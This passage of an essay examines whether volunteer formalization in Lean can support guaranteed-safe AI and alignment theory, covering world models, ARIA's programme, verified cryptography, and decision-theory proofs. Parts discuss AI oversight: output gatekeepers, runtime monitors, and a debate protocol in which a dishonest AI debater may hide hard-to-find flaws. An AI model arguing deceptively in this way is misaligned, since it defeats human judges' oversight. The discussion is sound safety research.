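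| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Randomized tests made from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | An automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
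| 5 | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
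| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A Lean proof can reach level 9, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider sufficient for formal proofs because people only have to understand the small program that checks them.

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to learn or write much of the model. They don't think anyone can predict human behaviour with a model that is both accurate and readable. Instead, the model could list a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for all of them.

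Specifications get harder to write as a system's job gets broader. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must not collide with anything. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, they would need a definition of harm and a model of what readers might do with the advice. A simpler measure of harm may work in normal situations and then fail once an AI system starts minimizing it.

### A car that stops in the proof

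Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when it detects a wall 30 metres ahead and brakes. In the world model, the brakes reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second. After *t* seconds of braking, the car has therefore travelled 20*t* − 4*t*² metres. The specification is that this distance always stays below 30, and Lean accepts a one-line proof:

```lean
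theorem never_reaches_wall (t : ℝ) : 20 * t - 4 * t ^ 2 < 30 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (2 * t - 5)]
```

The proof uses the fact that a square is never negative. Since 20*t* − 4*t*² equals 25 − (2*t* − 5)², the distance is never more than 25 metres, which the car reaches after 2.5 seconds, when it stops. For larger *t*, the formula has the car rolling backwards. Real brakes don't do that, but this mistake in the model is harmless because it doesn't bring the car closer to the wall.

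On a wet road, the same brakes might slow the car at only 6 m/s². The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is now 400/12, or 33.3 metres, so the car hits the wall at about 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h). Lean still correctly accepts the theorem, because 20*t* − 4*t*² is less than 30. The theorem doesn't account for the road surface or a delay before braking, and a delay of a quarter of a second would use up the whole 5-metre margin even on a dry road.

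An engineer can make the model safer by making it less exact. If it specifies only that the brakes achieve at least 5 m/s², the car can stop within 30 metres from any speed up to about 17.3 metres per second, on wet or dry roads. However, it has to drive more slowly on dry roads than necessary. On ice, where the brakes might achieve only 1 m/s², the guarantee fails again.

For a real self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues would include the weather in the world model and add runtime monitors. These check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold, and hand over control to a more cautious backup system if they don't. The monitor would have to detect the ice before the car needed to brake, because the backup system couldn't prevent a crash once the car was sliding towards a wall.

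Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and the car makes ten decisions a second. An hour's drive has 36,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a safe hour is about 96.5 per cent, which is far too low for a car. Somebody also has to justify the one-in-a-million figure with measurements, which Lean can't provide.

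### ARIA's move to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 and will run until the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, launched it, and his co-author Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. It planned to give £18 million to one organization to develop the necessary machine learning.

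In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that plan shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA redirected the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

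ARIA then dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, such as energy networks and clinical trials, and chose cybersecurity as its main application. It explained that high-risk AI was becoming openly available, contrary to its original assumption. Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Existing projects could finish their first phase. World models take a lot of work to build. For one project, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

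Since 4 September 2026, ARIA has accepted applications from "Blue Teams", which build security-critical software and prove its main security properties. The teams must state their assumptions and the attacks they are defending against. They work in eight-week periods, and a separate team tries to break each system. ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent. Software is also the part of the agenda that is easiest for many people to work on together.

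### Five kinds of work

The earlier comparison of mass collaborations suggested five conditions for success. The work needed for guaranteed-safe AI meets them to very different degrees.

| Kind of work | Precise goal | Separate pieces | Cheap checking | Varied tasks left for people | Volunteers' interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying software with an agreed specification | Yes | Yes, often one function at a time | Yes | Yes, but AI is taking over the proofs | High for software they use |
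| Formalizing supporting theory | Yes, once somebody chooses the theorems | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same reservation | Mostly among specialists |
| Certifying neural networks | Yes for small controllers | Yes | Yes | Few, because programs do the search | Unclear |
| Writing specifications | No | Partly | Only in part | Yes | High where the system affects them |
| Building world models | No | Partly | No | Yes | Depends on the subject |

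The first three kinds produce something a computer can check. For specifications and world models, a computer can check whether a statement follows from a definition, but people have to decide whether the definition is right.

### Verifying software one function at a time

The operating system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert are the standard examples of fully verified software. Each took many person-years, according to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026). Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers in an earlier DARPA programme, even on a manned helicopter. But proving software correct had always scaled poorly to larger systems.

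AI has made verification much faster. Lean FRO (2026) describes a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language. A borrow checker stops one part of a program from changing data that another part is still using. The proof took 27 working days with AI assistance, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That is roughly four to five times faster, though nobody tested the estimate by also doing the proof without AI.

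Benchmarks from 2025 already look old. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports that the best model on the Verina benchmark wrote correct code for 61.4 per cent of the tasks but a successful proof for only 3.6 per cent. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* describes a different test, in which models given a specification had to write code with a proof. They succeeded on 27 per cent of the tasks in Lean and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language that leaves more of the proving to automatic tools. The Lean figure is probably much too low for current systems, since the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem came later.

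The Beneficial AI Foundation, Max Tegmark's organization, runs two open projects to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library that Signal and Tor both use. Much of the library does arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, with each number stored in five pieces. One function, `from_bytes`, converts 32 bytes (256 bits) into this form and ignores the top bit. A volunteer who overlooked this would write a specification that was false for half of all inputs and so could not be proved.

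Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek* explains how the Lean project divides the work. A program called Aeneas first translates the Rust code into Lean. A public table then lists every function and its progress. Contributors describe in words what a function should do, write that description in Lean, and prove that the code satisfies it. Mentioning a function's full name in an issue or pull request automatically adds a link to the table. Continuous integration accepts unfinished proofs marked `sorry`. Contributors may use pseudonyms, according to Reservoir's *Project to formally verify Dalek elliptic curve cryptography*.

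The other project uses Verus, a verification tool for Rust. The project's progress page, Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, lists 607 functions. At one count, contributors had specified 84 of them and fully verified 43, or about 7 per cent of the list, although the project may not need to verify every function. The site's counters track functions, so they don't show how much of the work strangers did.

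Even a complete proof would leave some attacks possible. A function can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret key by taking slightly longer for some keys than for others, and the Verus project doesn't cover such attacks. Its users also have to trust the Rust compiler, the hardware, Verus itself and the automatic prover Z3. Users of the Lean project have to trust Aeneas to translate the code faithfully. Tegmark (2026) presents a tool that lists every axiom and unfinished proof with the reason for each, so that readers can see what a claim like "verified" depends on.

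In April 2026 the foundation and Lean FRO announced a larger project called Signal Shot, with Signal as a partner. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes it as a challenge to the community. The goal is to verify the protocol that protects Signal's messages, along with its Rust code. Volunteers who use Signal have a reason to care about the result, which DARPA's players did not have for Hadoop.

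Companies may do much of this work themselves. Microsoft already uses Lean and Aeneas to verify new cryptographic code for Windows and its cloud services (*Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*). AI agents can also write many of the proofs that would once have suited volunteers. An engineer verifying Bitcoin's cryptography library writes in *Formal methods progress* that the proofs no longer feel like the bottleneck. The engineer is now mainly concerned with getting the specification right, which will probably take several revisions and feedback from others.

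Outsiders can also improve the tests for AI provers. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes how one programmer submitted 26 specifications in a language called SPARK to the foundation's benchmark. The submission includes a working solution for each specification and a checker that rejects cheating, such as code that assumes what it should prove. The checker also rejects any answer for which the verifier ran no checks, a mistake the programmer had once made. The task was well defined, one person could finish it, and the foundation can test the submission by running it.

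### Supporting theory and neural networks

Guaranteed-safe AI also needs ordinary theorems, which mathematicians can formalize the same way they formalized PFR. For example, the company Least Authority has a grant to write a Lean blueprint for two cryptographic protocols, STIR and WHIR, as the first step towards verifying them. Its *Advancing zkVMs with Formal Verification* sets out the plan.

Other theorems concern how to combine guarantees about parts of a system into a guarantee about the whole, where mistakes are easy to miss. Suppose one team proves that a boiler's pressure always stays safe if its temperature always does, and another proves that its temperature always stays safe if its pressure always does. Both theorems can be true of a boiler whose pressure and temperature are dangerously high. To rule this out, the teams need to show that both start at safe levels, and that if both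 are safe at one moment, both are safe at the next. Proving a general theorem that such conditions are enough would be a good task for volunteers, because many projects could use it and the proof doesn't depend on the details of any particular system.

Neural networks need different methods because nobody wrote their rules by hand. One approach uses a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a network controls a room's temperature. If it shrinks the gap between the room's temperature and the target by at least a tenth every minute, from any starting point up to 10 degrees away, the room will be within 1 degree of the target after 22 minutes. The certificate here is the size of the gap. For a complicated system, researchers can train a second neural network to serve as the certificate.

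A program can check the temperature example by dividing the range from −10 to 10 into small intervals and calculating limits on the network's output in each. Where the limits are too loose, it divides the interval again. If it finds a temperature at which the network fails, researchers can use it to train the network further. The intervals can be checked independently, but the program checks them all, so volunteers could do little except improve the method or lend computers.

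Another approach avoids verifying the network at all. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, describes a system with two controllers. The advanced one may take any action as long as a simple backup could still bring the system to safety. In the car, a neural network could drive while a small program repeatedly checked that an emergency stop would still work a moment later, and braked if it would not. The proof then has to cover only the brakes and the small program, over a very short time.

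Researchers have also tried to replace a neural network with ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a system that examined a network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program that did the same thing, and used Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. The speaker called this a toy example, and doing the same for a language model would be much harder.

### Can a world model be good enough?

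The best-known criticism of the agenda is that a proof about a model does not establish what will happen in the world. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance rover as an example. Engineers verified that its landing software was free of certain programming errors, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

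Martinez Suñe accepts that every model is imperfect but argues that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, or that a car's brakes will achieve at least 5 m/s², without giving the exact value. Martinez Suñe also disputes Dickson's claim that the agenda's advocates expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

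A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the idea of finding useful models of this kind "risible" and said that nobody would need runtime monitors if the guarantees were real. The point about monitors seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions and a monitor checks whether they still hold. Whether useful models exist depends on the subject. Engineers can measure a car's worst braking on many surfaces, for example, and caution only makes the journey slower.

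People are much harder to model. Another reader asked how anyone could write a reliable model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A model that allowed for every possible reaction to a message would make almost every message look dangerous, so the verifier could approve hardly any. The co-author concedes much of this and doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, chaotic systems, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It suits electrical grids and supply chains better.

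Biology is more disputed. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a piece of DNA harmless would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The defence proposes a narrower test that checks whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people. This test doesn't require simulating the whole body, but it would wrongly reject some gene therapies, which also need to enter cells. It would also miss other kinds of harm, such as a crop disease, and predicting how every pair of proteins interacts is very difficult.

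Harm to other software is hard to specify too. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and accidentally triggers an unknown bug. To prove that the program could never do this, you would need a model of every server it might contact. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, wrote in the same discussion that he was mainly trying to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, and that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. That approach avoids the commenter's problem because engineers would need only the server's own code to prove that the server withstands every possible request.

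Dickson also doubts that a customer can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The defence proposes using cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware to link a proof to a particular system. This would show that nobody had swapped the software, but somebody would still have to inspect the car's brakes for wear.

The last disagreement is about scale. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would soon help with models and specifications, which he thought were most of the difficulty. The defence predicted that AI assistants would suggest parts of a model and find mistakes in it, as they already did for programmers. AI has since become much better at proofs, as both sides expected. The dispute about modelling is still open, and ARIA will produce less evidence on it now that it has dropped most of its physical applications.

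Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. The defence doesn't claim that it is. Its author wants to get useful work from AI systems that might be too dangerous to interact with directly, and says the approach would not make their goals good.

### What volunteers could finish

If AI agents write the proofs, volunteers could be more useful criticizing specifications and world models. Ammann's plan includes tools that help people find hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. She also lists how to build a community of contributors as an open question. So far, ARIA has given only one partner the job of attacking its verified systems.

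A counterexample to a specification is a natural unit of work for a volunteer. The specification for the car was that it never reaches the wall. A car that swerves into a crowd satisfies this, and so does one that stops suddenly on a motorway in case a wall appears. A volunteer could submit such a scenario with a Lean proof that it meets the specification. Lean would check the proof, and a few reviewers would decide whether the scenario was unacceptable. Their review would be quick if the scenario were short and described in plain words. Volunteers could also submit harmless scenarios that the specification forbids.

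A counterexample can also refute a world model. For example, a single reliable measurement of 6 m/s² on a wet road refutes a model in which the brakes always achieve 8 m/s². Lean could check a magma that refuted an implication, whoever had sent it, but it can't check whether a stranger measured a car's braking correctly or invented the number. Somebody the project trusts would have to repeat the measurement, which is the kind of manual checking that proof assistants had made unnecessary.

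Neither kind of counterexample shows how much work is left. When volunteers stop finding mistakes, the specification may be right, or they may have run out of ideas. A project could set a clearer goal by using a fixed list, such as 1,000 official reports of car accidents. For each report, a volunteer would describe the accident formally and prove that the world model allows it to happen and that the specification forbids it. If the first proof is impossible, the world model is missing something, such as wet roads. If the second is impossible, the specification is too weak. Each report would be a separate task, though some would be much harder than others, and anyone could see how many remained.

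Such a list would contain only accidents that had already happened, and an AI system might cause new ones. People would also have to check that each formal description matched its report, just as they check theorem statements. Even so, the list would test a specification more thoroughly than asking volunteers to read it and comment.

Volunteers should not decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to settle this through collective deliberation, and ARIA has invited social scientists to study how to combine the views of the people affected. Many contributors to formalization projects have been students or programmers. They may be very good at spotting errors in a specification, such as one that lets a car stop on a motorway, but they have no more right than anyone else to decide how many crashes a year are acceptable.

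## Decision theory and other alignment theory as a formalization project

A proof in decision theory follows from definitions and axioms and needs no physical measurements, so strangers could write it together in Lean, as they did for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture. People working alone or in pairs have already formalized several classic theorems in the field. But many of the field's main disputes are about which definitions and axioms to use, and a proof assistant can't settle those.

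### Utility and voting theorems

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about choosing between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. The theorem assumes four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r*.
- **Continuity:** if *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *q*, and another is worse.
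- **Independence:** if *p* is better than *q*, it stays better when you mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the lottery with the highest average utility. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalized this theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a single-author Lean version.

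Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 concerns rules that combine individual rankings of at least three alternatives into a group ranking. It requires that the group prefer *b* to *a* whenever everyone does, and that the group's ranking of *a* against *b* depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that only dictatorships, which always follow one person's preferences, meet both conditions.

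At least six people or pairs have formalized Arrow's theorem. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow describes two Isabelle proofs of about 350 and 300 lines. Freek Wiedijk's Mizar version has 1,121 lines. According to *Formalizing Arrow's theorem*, it took him three days, after he had abandoned a first attempt that took two. Peter Gammie wrote another version in Isabelle. Andrew Souther and Benjamin Davidson spent a summer on a Lean version, which Souther announced in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2021). *Analysis of Boolean functions in Lean* and Liang's *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* each provide another.

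Later authors would have had less reason to start again if Mathlib had included the first Lean proof. When Souther announced the proof, Kim Morrison asked whether Mathlib would soon have a social choice folder and warned that a separate repository needs regular updates to keep working. Souther later posted *Social Choice in mathlib* (2021) to ask how to submit the work. In *lunatic at large's shortform*, a user of the forum LessWrong still found game theory almost completely absent from Mathlib.

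Nipkow recommended translating the whole subject systematically instead of formalizing a few main results. Some people have begun to do this. *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* formalizes Amartya Sen's book of the same name chapter by chapter, and *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* defines general concepts for comparing voting methods.

### An axiom that only an indifferent agent can satisfy

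Li's paper shows how easy it is to misstate an axiom in decision theory. The continuity axiom should apply only when *p* is strictly better than *q* and *q* strictly better than *r*. The version printed in the paper, in both ordinary notation and Lean, also applies when *p* and *q* are equally good.

Suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle. Let *p* and *q* both be a car for certain, and let *r* be a bicycle for certain. Li's axiom then requires some gamble between the car and the bicycle to be better than the certain car. But independence requires every such gamble to be worse, because the gamble replaces part of the chance of a car with a chance of a bicycle, so the agent cannot satisfy both axioms.

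The same argument works for any two lotteries that the agent doesn't consider equally good, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies the printed axioms. The theorem is true of this agent, since you can give every outcome the same utility, but it doesn't apply to an agent that prefers some lotteries to others.

An automatic search for a contradiction in the assumptions would not have found the problem, because the indifferent agent satisfies them. A simple test would have revealed it, since anyone trying to prove that an agent who prefers a higher chance of getting a car satisfies the axioms would soon have got stuck.

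### Two programs that prove they will cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

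Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied computer programs that play the game and can read each other's source code. A program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everyone else. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code would end the cooperation.

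A program called FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if Peano Arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.

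If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, then so is each FairBot's cooperation. Each program would therefore find the proof it needs and cooperate, making the statement true. This reasoning only involves reading the two programs, so it can be carried out in Peano Arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable in Peano Arithmetic that both cooperate, and so they do. The argument still works if different people wrote the FairBots in different programming languages.

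A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that a version that checks every proof up to a given length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. But the search could take impractically long, and real opponents seldom provide reliable access to their source code.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, though it could safely have defected and scored 3. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. For this second proof, it may assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

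### Half a million pairings

No algorithm can predict how every pair of programs will act toward each other. FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a simpler class called modal agents, whose choices depend only on what can be proved about how their opponents act toward them and toward certain simpler agents. Barasz and colleagues show that a program can calculate the outcome for any two modal agents, and two of the researchers wrote such a program to check the group's results.

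The calculation goes through levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, a statement counts as provable if it is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement counts as provable there. The table gives the first player's choice in three pairings.

| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
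| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| 3 and above | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

The actual outcome is the choice that persists as the levels increase. For example, DefectBot defects at level 0, so FairBot defects at level 1 and every level above it.

A statement of the form "this is provable" can change from true to false at a higher level, but never from false to true. Each pairing involves only finitely many such statements, so they all eventually stop changing, and the program can stop at the first level where none of them has changed.

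Suppose volunteers collected 1,000 modal agents. This would give 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 pairings, including games between an agent and itself. The organizers could divide these up much like the entries in the implication graph. They could also merge agents that behave identically, because no modal agent can tell them apart.

But there would be little reason to involve volunteers, since one program could calculate every outcome. The Equational Theories Project needed people because no program could settle every possible implication between laws. Volunteers would be more useful for proving general theorems about agents. One such theorem is that an agent that considers only how its opponent treats it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates too,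 so the agent must treat both the same way.

The completed table would not show which agent is best, either. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It rewards foolish opponents and punishes sensible ones, so adding enough TrollBots to the list could change which agent has the highest total score. More generally, for any two modal agents that behave differently, a third cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues did not find a useful definition of an optimal modal agent, and they list the question as open.

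### A Lean proof about AI debate

Formalized alignment theory also includes a theorem about debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a human judges. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a legal contract. An expert can't read every contract an AI system writes during training, but the two systems could narrow their disagreement to a few sentences for the expert to judge.

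They represent human judgement as an oracle, a source of yes-or-no answers whose workings nobody has to describe. The answers can vary at random, as people's judgements do. The honest debater must be able to win more than half the time, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. This is enough because repeating the debate raises the honest debater's chance of winning overall. If it wins each debate with probability 2/3, it wins a best of three with probability 20/27, about 74 per cent.

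The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task. The Lean code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, covers the version with random answers. Geoffrey Irving called the result "a fairly simple theorem" when he announced the code in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), and he hoped the definitions would be useful for later results.

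Researchers have since changed the debate protocol. A dishonest debater may offer an argument with a flaw that is very hard to find, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this with a new protocol. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that has to convince the verifier. The original theorem is still true, but it describes a protocol that researchers may no longer want to use. Some of the Lean definitions could still be useful, since the 2026 paper also studies computations that consult an oracle.

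### Mapping which axioms fit together

A better precedent for a large shared project comes from a field called ranking sets of objects. Suppose you can rank individual prizes and will receive one from a set, but you don't know which one or how it will be chosen. The problem is how to rank the sets.

Two principles for ranking sets of prizes seem hard to reject. Under dominance, adding a prize better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Under independence, if one set is better than another, adding the same new prize to both doesn't reverse their order. In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that no ranking of all the sets satisfies both principles if there are six or more prizes.

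To see why, number the prizes from 1, the worst, to 6, the best. First, every set must be exactly as good as the set containing only its best and worst prizes. For example, {1, 2} is better than {1}, so adding prize 3 to both makes {1, 2, 3} at least as good as {1, 3}. Similarly, {2, 3} is worse than {3}, so adding prize 1 to both makes {1, 2, 3} no better than {1, 3}.

If {4} were better than {2, 5}, adding 1 to both would make {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}. Filling in the middle prizes would then make {1, 2, 3, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which contradicts dominance. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {4}, and therefore better than {3}. Adding 6 to both makes {2, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}. Filling in again makes {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. But by dominance, adding 2 makes the set worse, and this contradiction proves the theorem.

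In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2014) automated the search for results of this kind. They took 20 axioms from the literature, which can be combined in about a million ways, and tested the combinations with up to eight prizes. For each combination, a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, determined whether any ranking satisfied the axioms.

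They also proved that if no ranking satisfies a set of axioms for a small number of prizes, none does for any larger number. This result, the Preservation Theorem, holds for axioms of a certain logical form. Each incompatible set the solver found therefore gave a general impossibility theorem. The search produced 84 of these theorems, not counting any with an unnecessary axiom. One of the 84 sets had been described as consistent in a paper from 2000. Another researcher corrected that mistake in 2003 but didn't prove that the axioms were incompatible.

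A similar map for decision theory would show which principles an agent can satisfy together and which imply others. An imaginary agent can refute an implication, just as a magma can. For example, an agent that always chooses the lowest chance of death, and considers its average winnings only to break ties, satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. But it violates continuity, because it prefers winning £1 to winning nothing and winning nothing to dying, yet it would choose winning nothing over any gamble between £1 and death, however small the chance of death. The other three axioms therefore don't imply continuity.

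Such a map would need more human work than Geist and Endriss's search. Lotteries involve infinitely many probabilities, so a solver can't list all the cases, and the Preservation Theorem covers only rankings of sets. Volunteers could construct agents and submit Lean proofs showing which axioms each agent satisfies or violates. Anyone proposing a new theory of rational choice could then look up whether its principles were compatible. If they weren't, people would still have to decide which principle to give up.

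### Newcomb's problem and disputes over premises

Newcomb's problem is a well-known example of a dispute that no proof has settled. A clear box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the contents of the boxes are already fixed when you choose. The dispute is over whether you should take only the opaque box or both.

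Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If you take only the opaque box, it probably contains the million, so you can expect $990,000 on average. Taking both gives an average of $11,000. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice can still change. Whatever the probability *p* that the million is already there, taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more. Lean accepts both calculations:

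```lean
theorem one_box_better : (0.01 : ℝ) * 1000000 + 1000 < 0.99 * 1000000 := by
  norm_num

theorem two_boxes_better (p : ℝ) : p * 1000000 < p * 1000000 + 1000 := by
  linarith
```

The theorems are consistent because the first lets the chance of finding the million depend on your choice, while the second keeps it fixed. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which calculation should guide you. A longer formal proof wouldn't settle it, because people would then disagree about the proof's assumptions.

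The underlying difficulty is defining a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if you did something you may not do. Ordinary logical implication won't work, because a false assumption implies anything. Suppose we have proved that a program takes only the opaque box. Lean will then accept both "if the program takes both boxes, it receives $10 billion" and "if the program takes both boxes, it receives nothing".

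Barasz and colleagues use provability for this purpose. They describe the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs as analogous to Newcomb's problem, and some proposed alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory inspired their work. Their results show what follows from one way of treating counterfactuals, so someone can accept every proof and still think an agent should reason differently.

People also disagree about the axioms. Maurice Allais described a choice between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million, and many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Together these choices violate the independence axiom, because the two pairs differ only in whether both options include an 89 per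 cent chance of £1 million or of nothing. Lean can check that the choices violate the axiom, but not whether the people are irrational or the axiom is too strict.

### Formalizing before the concepts settle

Formalizing a theory early can expose mistakes and hidden assumptions. Nipkow found that John Geanakoplos's published proof of Arrow's theorem skipped cases in which two of the alternatives being compared were the same. A 2005 revision still missed some of them, as did Noam Nisan's 2007 version. Nipkow also found that one proof didn't need the usual assumption that there are finitely many alternatives.

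Wiedijk used Mizar to find exactly where his proof used the assumption that there are at least three alternatives. It did so in three places, one of which needed only two alternatives. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026), which formalizes theorems about when utility functions exist, reports that dividing the work into separate parts exposed a false claim about uniqueness. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* repository accompanies a paper on the assumptions behind Robert Aumann's theorem. Aumann proved that two people with the same initial beliefs can't disagree if each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. An AI prover produced formal proofs, and people cleaned up the final version by hand.

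These examples all concern theorems whose main concepts were already fairly clear. Even for these, Nipkow was unsure whether formalization would lead to new insights into social choice. For a newer theory, a convenient formal definition could hide the question that most needs an answer. In his first proof, Nipkow represented each person's preferences by a utility function because Isabelle handles arithmetic well, but this automatically makes all preferences complete and transitive. If a shared library of decision theory did the same, nobody could use it to study whether a rational agent may find two options impossible to compare.

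Nipkow wrongly adds that a utility function can represent any such ranking if there are no more alternatives than real numbers. Suppose an agent ranks options by safety and uses money only to break ties, and both can be any real number. At each level of safety, $2 would need a higher utility than $1, so some fraction would lie between the two utilities. Because safety comes first, these gaps wouldn't overlap, and each level would need a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no utility function can represent this ranking. Nipkow's proof doesn't use this claim, so Isabelle never checked it.

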